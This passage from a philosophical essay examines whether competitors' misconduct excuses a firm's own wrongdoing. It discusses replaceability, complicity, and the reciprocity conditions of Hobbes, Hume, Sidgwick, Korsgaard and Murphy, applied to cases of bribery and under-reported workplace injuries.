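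Refusing can also change what other people are willing to do. Glover observed that a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons raises the standing of that work among colleagues who respect him. The applicants he beats will probably complain about the shortage of posts and do nothing to discredit the research. If he turns the job down on principle, he discredits the research a little and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover wrote that such acts "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

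The effect sometimes feeds on itself, in what Glover called a spiral. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls and still fewer people buy it. Standards among competing firms can spiral similarly. In the assurance game with factory filters, a firm keeps its filter only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If a public refusal to cut corners raises the rival's confidence from 60 to 70 per cent, the rival keeps its filter as well, and a calculation that treats *p* as fixed leaves this out.

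In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart, the philosopher Bernard Williams complained that some appeals to remote effects are so implausible that nobody would believe them if they didn't support the respectable answer. He had a point, since few people will ever hear that an unknown chemist has turned down a job. Glover conceded that if the scientist has little influence, a large family to support and no other prospects, the side effects of taking the job may not outweigh the benefits. The effect on norms is a much better reason to refuse for a famous scientist or a market leader than for someone whose refusal few people would notice.

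### Conscience in a competitive market

Dewatripont and Tirole modeled how competition affects suppliers who find the replacement argument convincing. They found that for most suppliers, competition does not necessarily lower standards, even though each new rival makes replacement more likely.

In their model, each supplier chooses a price and a standard of conduct. Suppliers want profit but also care about harm, some more than others. Customers may actually prefer low standards, as a patient does who wants opioids or a false sick note. The main result needs three assumptions:

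- Suppliers are consequentialists who care about harm in proportion to how much they sell, so that two tonnes of pollution trouble them twice as much as one.
- The cost of behaving better also rises in proportion to output.
- Suppliers are free to change their prices.

A hypothetical clinic can prescribe opioids carefully or carelessly. Careful prescribing adds €1 to the cost of each visit and makes the visit worth €2 less to patients who want the pills. The clinic can keep these patients by cutting its price by €2, so being careful costs it €3 a visit in total. The owner will be careful if she values the harm avoided at more than €3 a visit, regardless of how many clinics compete with hers.

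Competition does make high standards more expensive in one way, because a careful clinic that doesn't cut its price loses more patients when there are more clinics nearby. But competition also reduces profit margins, so the clinic loses less money with each patient who leaves. Under the three assumptions these two effects cancel out exactly. Dewatripont and Tirole express the supplier's choice as

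α*W′* = *c′* + φ′.

Here α is the weight the supplier gives to social welfare relative to profit, and *W′* is the social benefit per sale of a slightly higher standard. On the other side of the equation, *c′* is the extra cost of production and φ′ is what the higher standard costs the customer. The equation does not depend on how many customers would leave for a rival. The result holds whether suppliers care about the harm done by the whole industry or only about their own.

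This doesn't mean competitive markets are ethical. In the model, a supplier who cares little about harm behaves badly with or without competitors. The result also doesn't cover suppliers who object to the act itself, regardless of how many units they sell. Their standards fall if competition increases their sales, because misconduct becomes more profitable while their objection stays the same size. Their standards rise if new rivals split the market into smaller shares, because each supplier then has less to gain from misconduct.

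The result also fails when prices are fixed. A clinic whose fee is set by the government can't offer patients a discount to make up for being careful, so it can attract more of them only by being less careful. New York's emissions-testing garages, whose fees were capped, were in much the same position. Bad conduct also encourages more bad conduct in such markets, because a supplier who cuts corners to win customers from careless rivals can reason that those customers would have caused as much harm elsewhere.

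The most important exception for higher standards concerns suppliers who are much more ethical than their rivals. Suppose competition from careless clinics has cut the careful clinic's margin to €2 a visit, before subtracting the €3 cost of being careful. The clinic would lose €1 on every visit, and the owner would have to lower her standard or close, however much she cares. Non-profit suppliers face the same limit, because they have no profit to sacrifice. In the model, when customers prefer low standards and competition is extremely intense, all suppliers converge on the standard of the least ethical profit-making firm. A single such firm entering a market of non-profits is enough to cause this.

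Dewatripont and Tirole cite as evidence a 2005 study of American hospitals by Arnould and colleagues. It found that non-profit hospitals facing more competition from profit-making ones put more weight on financial results when they set managers' pay and decided whom to replace. Donors also gave these hospitals less. The study measured how hospitals managed their executives, not how well they treated patients, so it supports the model only indirectly. Dewatripont and Tirole would rather shield non-profits from this competition than weaken competition in general.

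A firm with a higher standard than its rivals is quite likely to fall under this exception, so the reassuring main result may not apply to it. Dewatripont and Tirole's model also leaves out Shleifer's concern that owners become less willing to pay for their principles as they get poorer, because its suppliers value a given harm at the same number of euros whatever their income. The model is therefore a good answer to the claim that competition must corrupt everyone, but it offers less reassurance to a scrupulous firm with shrinking margins.

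Experiments suggest that people are more willing to cause harm when someone else is likely to cause it anyway. In one by Armin Falk and colleagues, which Dewatripont and Tirole describe, participants chose between ten euros and a mouse's life. Some decided alone, and others were in groups of eight where the mouse survived only if all eight gave up the money. People in the groups kept the money much more often than those who decided alone, and each could reasonably assume that someone else in the group would cause the mouse's death.

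But people don't use this excuse everywhere. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper by the economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, compared selfish acts that a social norm condemned with selfish acts that no norm covered. Participants were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place, but only when no norm covered the act. In the journal version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) were more cautious, describing their data as consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

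If that is right, most people aren't simply calculating *h* − *p* × *h′*, because a replacement does as much damage under a norm as without one. The experiments also give some support to Glover's point about refusals. A refusal that helps maintain a norm may make other people less willing to step in.

### Integrity and complicity

Williams challenged the premise that only results matter. He imagined George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health, who has young children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

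In the terms used above, *p* is 1 and *h′* is greater than *h*, so refusing makes things worse, and it would also leave George's family poor. Williams still thought it would be wrong to conclude that George should take the job. He did not base this on how miserable the work would make George, since a consequentialist can count that misery, and Williams accepted that one man's bad feelings would often weigh little against everything else.

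Williams was arguing against what he called negative responsibility, the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do ourselves. If that were true, George's choice would depend on the zealous chemist's ambitions. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, and he would have to put that aside because a stranger has the opposite aim. Williams called this demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

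Williams thought integrity could be outweighed. In his other example, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, though not as easily as a utilitarian would. He left open why the two cases differ, but suggested it might matter that the captives are in front of Jim, while a weapon's future victims are elsewhere and may never exist.

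Glover was unconvinced. The view he was criticising came from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet dissident, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to take part in them. Glover admired people who live like this, but he thought their admirers confuse good character with right action. He thought that if Jim can't bring himself to shoot, a fine trait has too strong a hold on him, and that if Jim refuses because he has read Williams and wants to preserve his integrity, he is letting nineteen other people die to keep his own hands clean.

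Integrity is an awkward defence for a company, which hasn't built a life around its convictions, though its owners and employees may have. Complicity fits companies better. A person is complicit in a wrong if they knowingly take part in it, even if it would have happened without them. A getaway driver is still to blame for a robbery if the gang had a second driver ready. If ten soldiers shoot an innocent prisoner and any one bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway, but if that excused them, nobody would be to blame for his death.

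Consequentialists can answer that the soldiers acted wrongly as a group, or that blaming each of them will deter others. Either reply preserves the verdict, but consequentialists who give it must admit that it is not enough to ask what difference one person made. Complicity, however, can't easily explain why Jim should shoot, since he would be taking part in a massacre to reduce it. Most plausibly, complicity is a serious reason to refuse, strongest when taking part would achieve little, and saving enough people can outweigh it.

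So the firm bidding for the port can't excuse a bribe just by showing that another bidder would have paid one. The bribe would still make the firm a party to the sale of a public contract, even if the taxpayers end up no worse off.

### Taking part in order to do less harm

The best-known defence of working in a harmful industry starts from the same calculation. William MacAskill argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) that what someone achieves in a job is the difference between what they do and what their replacement would have done. This applies to good jobs as well as bad ones. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, taking the job saves one additional life a week.

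MacAskill then considered Sophie, who could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. If she refuses, someone else will do the job and probably keep the money. She cares about the climate, so she might find ways to emit less than her replacement would. In that case, he argued, her taking the job makes nobody worse off, and the people her work supposedly harms would want her to take it.

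MacAskill treated financial speculation as a harder case. Speculation can make the price of wheat more volatile, which harms the world's poor. A trader would also make different deals from her replacement, so she would hurt different people. He thought she could justify this if she did less harm overall than her replacement, or if her donations did far more good than her trading did harm. He excluded what he called reprehensible careers, such as contract killing and child trafficking.

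MacAskill's historical examples were Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran factories for the Nazis inefficiently and used the proceeds to save about 1,200 Jews, and Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx. MacAskill granted that Williams might be right about George, but replied that many people choosing a career have no such deep commitment against the jobs open to them. Others may have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner who refuses to work for an oil company might be protecting a habit of disapproval in a way that harms the climate.

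One answer is that *p* is lower than MacAskill assumed. He reasoned that because lucrative jobs are competitive, someone else would fill them. But Todd's range implies that each extra worker adds a substantial fraction of a job to the industry, and Todd said that people should not treat the direct harm as negligible. A donor in a harmful job would then have to weigh the harm she does against the good her donations do.

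Another answer is that the job may change the person who takes it. MacAskill acknowledged that people who take such jobs may burn out or absorb their colleagues' values, and suggested that they announce their plans publicly or sign a legally binding promise to donate. Glover worried about someone who takes a weapons job intending to work as slowly as he can without getting fired. Such a person has to deceive his colleagues every day. Glover doubted that anyone could confine so much dishonesty to one part of life, although Schindler, who was exceptional, managed to.

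MacAskill's argument combines two claims that people often treat as one. The first, "my refusal changes nothing," is that *h* equals *p* × *h′*. If true, this removes one reason to refuse, but any reason to take part has to come from elsewhere, such as Sophie's donations or a firm's profits. The second, "by taking part, I can do it less badly," is that *h* is less than *p* × *h′*, which is itself a reason to take part. The claims can't both be true of the same act, because a company that behaves exactly as its replacement would is not an improvement on it.

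A company that claims it would do less harm than a rival also needs evidence that the rival is likely to step in. Suppose the waste company would make 80 people ill and its rival 100. If the chance of replacement is 90 per cent, taking the contract prevents ten illnesses on average. If the chance is only 70 per cent, refusing prevents ten on average, even though the company is safer than its rival. Doing 20 per cent less harm than a rival justifies taking part only if the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to step in.

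A company that relies on this claim has to stay better than its rival, so it can't use the rival's conduct as a reason to lower its own standard. Suppose the waste company wins the contract when the chance of replacement is 90 per cent, and later adopts its rival's cheaper methods to compete. It now makes 100 people ill instead of 80. On average, ten fewer people would have become ill if it had stayed out.

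## Duties that depend on others keeping them

The firm bidding for the port could also argue that honest bidding is a duty bidders owe one another, and that its rivals released it from that duty when they started bribing. This argument relies on a reciprocity condition, which makes a duty binding only if others can reasonably be expected to keep it too. Unlike the replacement argument, it could release the firm even if refusing to bribe would save taxpayers a lot of money.

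### Keeping faith with the faithless

In *The Prince*, a handbook for rulers written around 1513, Machiavelli advised a ruler to break his word when keeping it would harm him and his reasons for giving it no longer held. He wrote that this would be bad advice if people were good, but "because they are bad, and will not keep faith with you", a ruler need not keep faith with them. In an earlier chapter, he warned that anyone who always acts well among so many who don't will come to ruin.

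Machiavelli's reciprocity condition is very loose. He thinks people in general are faithless, and that this releases a ruler from a promise even to an honest ally who has never broken one. The deceiver he most admires is Pope Alexander VI, who swore great oaths, ignored them, and always found somebody to believe him. Machiavelli doesn't suggest that these people had cheated Alexander first. The real limit he places on a ruler is necessity, since a ruler should not depart from the good if he can avoid it.

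Hobbes set a stricter condition in *Leviathan* (1651). His laws of nature are rules that make peace possible, such as keeping agreements, showing gratitude and judging disputes fairly. In the chapter *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, he argued that they always bind in conscience (*in foro interno*), meaning that they "bind to a desire they should take place". They bind in action (*in foro externo*) only where people have some security that others will keep them too, because rules meant to preserve life can't require anyone to become prey to others.

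Making a duty depend on others keeping it gives people less freedom than it first appears to. Anyone who has enough assurance about others and still breaks the rules is choosing war. Even without that assurance, conscience requires a sincere and constant effort to bring the rules into effect. A company that says it can't afford to behave well until its rivals do should therefore be working to bring about rules that bind them all. If it opposes every inspection scheme that would do so, there is reason to doubt that it wants the rules.

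Hobbes also rejected Machiavelli's view of promises. He argued that we must keep agreements even with people who habitually break theirs, because if a person's fault is enough to release us from an agreement, it should have been enough to stop us from making it. Where there is no government, an agreement that relies on mutual trust does lapse once one side has reasonable grounds for suspicion, because whoever performs first can't make the other do the same. But those grounds must arise after the agreement is made, so a state that signs a treaty with a notorious cheat can't later use the cheat's old reputation to get out of it.

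He also warned that nobody can survive without a government unless they have allies, and that someone who openly says it is reasonable to deceive those who help him can keep allies only by their mistake.

### Hume's ruffians

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, reached a similar condition from a different premise. In *Of Justice* (1751), he argued that rules about property and promises exist because they are useful and bind only while they remain so. If food and shelter were unlimited, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck, a survivor may seize anything that will keep him afloat, whoever owns it.

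Hume then imagined a virtuous man who falls among ruffians, far from any law. The man may arm himself with any sword or shield he finds, whoever owns it. His respect for justice no longer makes him or anyone else safer, so "he must consult the dictates of self-preservation alone". Hume applied the same reasoning to a civilized nation at war with barbarians "who observed no rules even of war". That nation must also stop observing the rules "where they no longer serve to any purpose", and make every encounter "as bloody and pernicious as possible to the first aggressors".

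Hume's case of the ruffians differs greatly from his case of war. Everyone around the virtuous man is a ruffian, but a nation at war includes children as well as soldiers who kill prisoners. A rule against killing children still protects them however badly their army behaves, so by Hume's own test of usefulness it should still bind. His argument works better for a rule such as respecting white flags, which loses its purpose if the enemy uses them to set ambushes.

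Hume could have made this distinction. When he described a society on the point of starvation, he allowed people to provide for themselves only by means "which prudence can dictate, or humanity permit". Humanity therefore limits what people may do even where justice no longer applies. But he did not repeat this limit when he discussed the barbarians.

### Sidgwick's limits

Henry Sidgwick, a philosopher at Cambridge, worked out in much more detail how far others' misconduct changes what we may do. In *Public Morality*, a talk he gave to an essay club in January 1897, he argued against the view that a state's own interest overrides every moral rule, which he associated mainly with German writers of his time. As a utilitarian, he accepted that the end justifies the means and thought nothing else could, but he held that the end had to be the well-being of humanity at large, not just of one country.

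Sidgwick also doubted that the freedom to do wrong could be limited to acting for the nation. He expected that governments allowed to lie and cheat for the nation would soon do so to stay in power, and that political parties and social classes would claim the same freedom against their fellow citizens.

Still, he thought a view so popular among thoughtful people was probably partly right, and he found the sound part in Hobbes. He accepted that the duty to act well depends on a reasonable expectation that others will do the same, though only "with careful limitations and qualifications". He thought Hobbes had exaggerated how lawless life is without a common government, since states would hardly keep making treaties if they expected nobody to honour them. He also thought a virtuous person would be in much the same position as a state if the ordinary standards of their society were as low as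 those between governments.

Sidgwick's first limit is that a state cannot justify its conduct merely by pointing out that other states, even most of them, do the same. If it could, he argued, "moral progress would be almost impossible" between states. Common practice would excuse every state from improving on it. European states had repeatedly got away with unprovoked attacks, and Sidgwick concluded that states with such neighbours have wider rights and duties of self-protection, not that they may launch unprovoked attacks themselves. A state's response should depend on the danger that others' misconduct creates and on what is needed to meet it.

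How much a rival's misconduct excuses depends on the rule. Few people condemn a general who spreads false reports to mislead the enemy, or a detective who deceives criminals. Sidgwick thought diplomats had less freedom to lie, but that a plot could justify a counterplot, at least if nothing else would defeat it. He was stricter about promises, and held that a government may not make one it intends to break, even to a government that has done the same. He thought the proper defence was to stop relying on that government's promises.

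States that break treaties usually offer an excuse, such as an ambiguous term or a change of circumstances. Sidgwick thought that if a government habitually stretched such excuses, other governments could claim a similar freedom in dealing with it, at least when their need was urgent.

For Sidgwick, breaking a treaty is completely justified only when a country has an urgent need and the other side has committed similar misconduct. Suppose two countries have a treaty that limits how much fish each may take from a shared sea, and one of them regularly exceeds its limit by straining the meaning of the text. If a failed harvest leaves people in the other country hungry, that country may read the text just as loosely. If nobody there is hungry and it only wants to retaliate, it has an excuse but no justification. If its neighbour has kept the treaty faithfully, hunger alone does not fully justify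 a breach.

Retaliation without need is unjustified because of its effect on other countries. Sidgwick wrote that it sets a bad precedent and "tends to depress the customary standard of morality between nations". The neighbour can cite the breach next year to defend a breach of its own, and so can countries with no interest in that sea. A series of retaliations, each understandable by itself, can therefore steadily lower the standard.

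Sidgwick applied the same test to treaties that a victor imposes by force. A promise to a robber probably doesn't bind the victim. But if defeated countries could ignore treaties in the same way, victors would have a reason to crush them completely instead of making peace. Yet if such treaties bound for ever, a well-timed attack would become even more tempting. He settled on a compromise that he admitted was vague, in which forced treaties bind at first but gradually stop binding as time passes and circumstances change.

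Some of Sidgwick's contemporaries argued that governments must be less scrupulous than individuals because, like trustees, they look after other people's interests. Managers make the same argument about shareholders. Sidgwick thought the argument applied only within a very narrow range. A trustee may have to refuse to be generous at the beneficiaries' expense, but must still be just. And if the public supports a generous but risky policy, the government may take risks that would otherwise be wrong.

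The main weakness in Sidgwick's account is that each state decides for itself whether its need is urgent and whether the other side misbehaved first. He knew this, having admitted in an earlier lecture, *The Morality of Strife* (1890), that the right of self-defence between states is "very difficult to limit". A state may strike first against an attack that an enemy is unmistakably preparing. It can then easily move to striking at an attack it merely fears, and then to stopping a neighbour from growing strong. He also observed that both sides in a war usually believe they are in the right. In 1870, for example, many French people assumed the invading Germans must know they were brigands.

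So two states can each sincerely believe that they meet both of Sidgwick's conditions, and each can treat the other's response as new misconduct. He hoped arbitration would settle some disputes, but he expected states to keep judging the most important ones themselves. His advice to them is good, though the governments that most need it are unlikely to take it. He advised a state to look at the dispute from its opponent's side, check whether its own conduct follows the principles it invokes, and then ask whether the opponent's principles contain some truth.

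### A Kantian view of dealing with evil

Sidgwick judged exceptions by their consequences. Immanuel Kant held that moral rules bind whatever other people do, and he notoriously wrote that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where your friend is. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks Kant's principles allow an exception in this case.

Kant stated his basic principle in several ways that he believed were equivalent, but Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argued that two of them give different answers about whether you may lie to a murderer looking for his victim. The Formula of Universal Law forbids any policy that would defeat its own purpose if everyone in the same situation followed it. Borrowing money on a false promise fails this test, because if everyone who needed money did it, nobody would believe the promises. Lying to the murderer passes.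 He is hiding that he is a murderer and assumes you don't know, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers.

The Formula of Humanity is stricter. It requires us to treat people only in ways they could agree to. Nobody can agree to a lie, because a lie works only on someone who doesn't know it is one. It therefore forbids all lies, including the one to the murderer.

Korsgaard's solution uses the formulas at two levels. The Formula of Humanity sets the standard for ordinary life. When living up to it "would make you a tool of evil", it becomes a goal for the future instead of a rule for now, though it still helps to identify the least bad response. The Formula of Universal Law sets a minimum that applies however bad the circumstances are. She took this structure from the political philosopher John Rawls, who had separated principles for a society in which everybody complies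 from a minimum that holds everywhere. She also pointed out that Kant treated war similarly, drawing up laws of war that kept peace as the long-range goal.

Korsgaard, like Hobbes, thinks the ideal remains an aim even when it is not safe to act on it, but she adds a minimum standard for conduct in the meantime. She also thinks people who depart from the ideal should regret doing so, even when it was the right choice.

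Korsgaard permits lying only in narrow cases. You may lie to the murderer because he is deceiving you to use your honesty as his tool, not because his purpose is bad. So a company couldn't use her argument to justify deceiving a rival just because it thinks the rival is dangerous. Oddly, the argument no longer permits a lie if the murderer openly announces his purpose. Korsgaard says you should then refuse to answer, and may lie only if he forces you to answer.

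She also does not think that being allowed to lie is always a reason to do it. She imagines a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey to find people who qualify for his money. Under her argument, you may lie to him to get the money if you see through the pretence. But no duty of aid or self-respect gives you a reason to lie, and she thinks it is better to tell him you know what he is doing.

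It is hard to say whether bribery passes the Universal Law test when a firm's rivals also bribe. If the firm aims to win contracts by outbidding its rivals' bribes, its policy fails when every firm adopts it, because they can't all win. If it aims only to avoid a disadvantage, the policy still works when every firm adopts it. It is clearer that the argument from self-defence doesn't justify the bribe. The lie to the murderer deceives only the murderer, but taxpayers bear the cost of the bribe, and they have not tried to use the firm for anything.

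### Fair shares

People who ignore a duty often don't threaten those who keep it, but leave them more to do. In the standard example, from the philosopher Peter Singer, ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults are standing on the shore, each of whom could save all the children. If each adult should save one child and nine walk away, how many must the tenth save?

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy thinks that duties to help others should not normally grow because other people neglect them. In *The demands of beneficence*, Murphy (1993) proposed the Compliance Condition, under which a principle of beneficence should not demand more of people as they expect less compliance from others. Suppose 1,000 people could relieve a famine by giving £100 each, but half of them give nothing. A principle that told everyone to do as much good as possible could require £200 from each of the others.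 Murphy thinks the others still owe £100 each, although they may have to direct it differently now that there is less money.

Murphy (2000), in *Moral demands in nonideal theory*, argued that utilitarianism is unfair because it requires people who comply to make up for those who don't. He saw this unfairness, rather than how much utilitarianism demands, as the real problem with it. He based his argument on the idea that helping people in need is a project that we share.

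The political philosopher David Miller reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory*, Miller thinks it matters that the nine adults who left are moral agents, unlike a fallen tree blocking the way to the water. They remain responsible for the children they abandoned, and he thinks it would be wrong to shift the burden to the person who stayed.

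Neither philosopher would let the nine children drown. Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, though it would apply to repeated ones. Miller accepts that the tenth adult has a humanitarian obligation to save the nine, but denies that it is a duty of justice. This distinction matters in practice when several countries refuse to take their share of refugees. Stemplowska explains in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share* that, on the fair-share view, the remaining countries have no enforceable duty to take more. On her own view, they can have one under certain conditions.

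Zofia Stemplowska's main objection is that Murphy has no good reason to fix people's shares at one moment. If five adults leave the pond, the remaining five can divide the work again and save two children each. Murphy needs the original division to stand, but it is unclear when that division happened, since one adult may have arrived at 10.05 and the next twenty seconds later. And if one adult quickly saves all ten children, the others no longer have to save anyone, so what each person must do already depends on what others have done.

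Murphy could answer this last point by saying that the Compliance Condition stops duties from growing when others do less, and accepting that they shrink when others do more. But he would still have to explain why fairness among the rescuers should limit what a drowning child can expect from them.

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, suggests a better account of the unfairness. The tenth adult must save all the children, and is treated unfairly by having to do so. Those who left have wronged both the children they failed to help and the person who had to do their work. On this view, the rescuer has a grievance against the people who left, but it gives no reason to leave a child in the water. The rescuer's duty still has a limit. Kugelberg and Stemplowska note that many philosophers would excuse someone from a rescue that required a very large sacrifice, but this depends on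 the size of the sacrifice, not on whether the cause was other people's negligence or a fallen tree.

Even if Murphy is right, his argument gives little support to someone who wants to lower a standard. He argues only that we need not do more when others do less. If a company gives 1 per cent of its profits to flood relief and its rivals give nothing, it need not raise its contribution to 3 per cent, but their failure to give doesn't entitle it to stop.

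Murphy also applied the argument only to duties to help. In his 2000 book he wrote that with constraints such as the one against killing, "we are not in it together, but each on our own", so the idea of doing more than a fair share does not apply to them.

### Whose claims a rival's conduct can cancel

The reciprocity condition is most convincing for duties of mutual benefit, where the people who bear the burden are also the ones who gain. Suppose two fishing fleets agree to stay in port during the spawning season so that both will catch more later. If one fleet sails anyway, it can't complain when the other does the same. The second fleet promised the first that it would stay in port in exchange for the same restraint, which the first hasn't shown.

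The case is harder if a third fleet has stayed in port, because the second fleet then harms a partner that kept the agreement. The second fleet can say it was defending itself against the first, but the third may reasonably ask whether the second was in real difficulty or just didn't want to lose out. Sidgwick's requirement of urgent need is most useful here, because it limits how much harm an honest party must accept from others who are merely protecting themselves.

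The condition fails when the victim is a third party. Suppose two tanneries stand upstream of a village and one starts dumping its waste in the river. The other tannery may have a grievance against its competitor, but the villagers have not broken any agreement. They never offered anything in exchange for clean water, and the polluting tannery has no authority to give up their claim to it.

Someone could reply that all duties of justice depend on reciprocity, so people outside the arrangement have no claim of justice. Hume accepted something close to this. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice, and that they could own nothing against our will.

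This is a serious drawback of the condition, because it makes the claims of the weak depend on the kindness of the strong. Hume himself observed that Europeans were tempted to imagine they stood in this relation to the people he called "barbarous Indians", and then threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". But a defender of his theory can say that humanity protects the villagers even if justice doesn't. In that case, the duty not to poison them still doesn't depend on what the other tannery does.

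A more serious objection is that keeping a rule can endanger outsiders, as when a scrupulous army loses to a brutal one. Sidgwick took account of this when he defended a wider right of self-protection for the sake of humanity at large as well as the state using it. But this argument depends on what would happen to the people at risk, and the rival's bad faith matters only as evidence of that. Anyone making this argument must show that breaking the rule would protect more people than it harms, which is much harder than showing that the other side broke it first.

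Some rules, such as the ban on bribery, protect both competitors and outsiders. A rival that breaks such a rule loses only its own claim to be protected by it. A bidder who bribes loses the right to complain if the firm bribes too, but honest bidders and taxpayers can still complain.

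## What a company may do when its competitors break the rules

Business ethicists disagree about what a firm may do when it is losing work to competitors who cheat. Suppose a building contractor with 500 workers records 20 injuries a year, or four for every hundred workers. It is bidding on a hospital wing, and the hospital gives extra points to firms with low injury rates. Two rivals run sites that are just as dangerous, but they record only half their injuries and report a rate of two. A fourth bidder has invested in guard rails and training, and truthfully reports a rate of three. The four bids are otherwise equal. The law requires firms to record every injury, though inspectors rarely check. If the contractor leaves out half its injuries, it can match the two rivals who cheat, but it will also rank above the safer firm.

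### Business as poker

Albert Carr's 1968 article in the *Harvard Business Review* is the best-known defence of a looser morality for business. According to Kirkpatrick's *A Critique of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”* (2002), Carr held that business ethics is essentially the ethics of a game, particularly poker. Nobody blames a poker player for betting heavily on a weak hand, because everyone at the table expects it. Carr thought it was just as mistaken to judge business people by the rules of private life.

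*Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, a teaching outline from the College of Charleston, separates Carr's factual claims from his moral ones. The factual claims are that common business practices break ordinary moral rules, that most business people accept these practices, and that a firm needs them to survive or succeed. The outline notes that survival and success are very different. Carr's moral claim is that these practices are legitimate as long as they obey the letter of the law.

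The standard objection is that customers and workers never agreed to play. People choose to sit down at a poker table and can leave when they like, but most people have to work and buy things, so telling them to leave if they dislike the rules doesn't answer the objection. People can also know what business is like without agreeing to it. The philosopher Arthur Applbaum pointed out that someone buying a used car may fully expect the dealer to lie about its defects without consenting to the lie, especially if the buyer has no good alternatives.

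*Of Dice and Men*, a later critique, adds that Carr treats poker as if it represented games in general, though only some games involve bluffing. It also argues that he confuses business as a whole with business as one player sees it. A tactic that helps one player can harm the game as a whole, and Carr's comparison gives no way to tell when it does.

Carr's view gives the contractor little defense for leaving half of its injuries out of its records. The law requires it to record every injury, so the omission is closer to hiding a card than to bluffing. Carr would presumably let the contractor exploit the wording of the law. If the law counted only injuries that a doctor had treated, the contractor could send injured workers to a nurse and record nothing. If no law required records, Carr's account would leave the injured workers with no grounds for complaint, although they never agreed to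 let anyone hide their injuries.

### When nobody enforces the rules

Carr relies on the law to set the limits, but some harms cross borders and no single government can prevent them. Manuel Velasquez considered these in *International Business, Morality, and the Common Good* (1992). He started from a claim in the usual reading of Hobbes, that people have no moral obligations where no authority can make others comply. Multinational companies are in that position with goods the whole world shares, such as the ozone layer or a stable climate. Velasquez concluded that they can't be said to have a duty to contribute to such goods. He called this deplorable and wanted an international agency that could enforce contributions.

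His argument holds only if companies do not deal with each other repeatedly and have no effective way to signal that they are reliable.

Repetition can change what it pays a company to do. Take the two factories that earn 10 each if both keep their filters and 8 each if both remove them, while one that removes its filter alone earns 13. Suppose each keeps its filter until the other removes one, after which neither ever uses a filter again. A factory that cheats gains 3 at once but loses 2 in every later year. If *d* is the chance, each year, that the two will compete for another year, the expected number of later years is *d*/(1 − *d*), so cheating pays only if

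3 > 2*d*/(1 − *d*),

which means that *d* is below 0.6. Factories that are more likely than this to meet again next year do better by keeping their filters, without any government.

Repeated dealings can hold two factories to a bargain only if each notices when the other cheats and its retaliation hurts mainly the cheat. A company that answered a rival's pollution by releasing more gas into the atmosphere would harm everybody. Repeated dealings are therefore more likely to protect a bargain between two neighbours than to protect the ozone layer, which thousands of companies can damage.

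When signals show a company that a rival is honest, the company no longer has Hobbes's reason for setting aside its duty, even if it would gain by exploiting that rival. Companies that can identify reliable partners can also deal with each other and avoid the rest.

In *Alternative Approaches and Assumptions* (1992), John Fleming called Velasquez's conclusion disturbing. He thought the missing authority was irrelevant, because the world's press watches multinationals and they have their own reasons to avoid a reputation for bad conduct. His argument is a good reply to the claim that the two conditions commonly hold, since a company with a public reputation is in effect dealing repeatedly with everyone who reads about it. But the argument gives companies a self-interested reason to behave well, not a duty, and it doesn't apply to harm that journalists can't see.

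Gulick (1992), in *International Business and the Common Good*, observed that multinationals have increasingly escaped control by playing governments off against each other. If so, a company can be partly to blame for the lack of enforcement, which makes that lack a weak defence for its own conduct.

Palmer (2001), in *Multinational Corporations and the Social Contract*, argued from Hobbes's own premises that self-interested companies have reason to accept the authority of law. He recognised that multinationals are hard to punish, because they can survive the loss of a branch and can threaten to withdraw from a country that depends on them. He proposed letting citizens or governments bring charges against a company's local branch for what another branch did abroad. National courts could then do some of what Velasquez wanted an international agency to do.

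Velasquez's argument gives the contractor little help, because the contractor works under a government that has safety laws, will meet the same rivals at the next tender, and could show its reliability by opening its records to an outside auditor. His conditions would be closer to holding if the contractor were building a single hospital in a country without inspectors, for a client it would never meet again. But Velasquez was discussing contributions to a shared good, whereas a worker whose broken wrist goes unrecorded has been wronged individually. If there were no obligations without an enforcer, the contractor would owe that worker nothing either, which is a reason to doubt the premise.

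### Breaking a rule in self-defence

Gregory Kavka's *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983) also starts from Hobbes but permits much less. Kavka imagined two rivals stuck in a lift, each pointing a loaded gun at the other. Pointing a gun at someone is normally wrong, but each may keep doing so because the other is. Kavka thought this was permissible because much of morality is a system of restraints that people accept for mutual benefit. Someone who has broken a rule can't complain when his victim breaks the same rule to recover the loss.

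He concluded that defensive violations are often permissible, especially when vital interests are at stake. He held that "offensive" violations, which aim to gain an advantage over people who follow the rule, remain wrong.

One of Kavka's examples was the Italian corporate tax system, as an American steel executive had described it. Companies reported profits 30 to 70 per cent below the true figure, and the authorities treated the reported figure as an opening bid. If officials assumed that every company reported half its profits, one that truthfully reported 10 million would be taxed as if it had earned 20 million. The manager of an American bank's Italian subsidiary insisted on reporting honestly, and the bank paid more than its fair share. Kavka admired the manager's honesty but denied that morality required it.

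Kavka placed four restrictions on defensive violations:

1. No legal authority effectively prevents the misconduct. A law that nobody enforces doesn't count.
2. The firm is vulnerable to its rivals. A company that dominates its industry can't claim that it has to cheat to survive.
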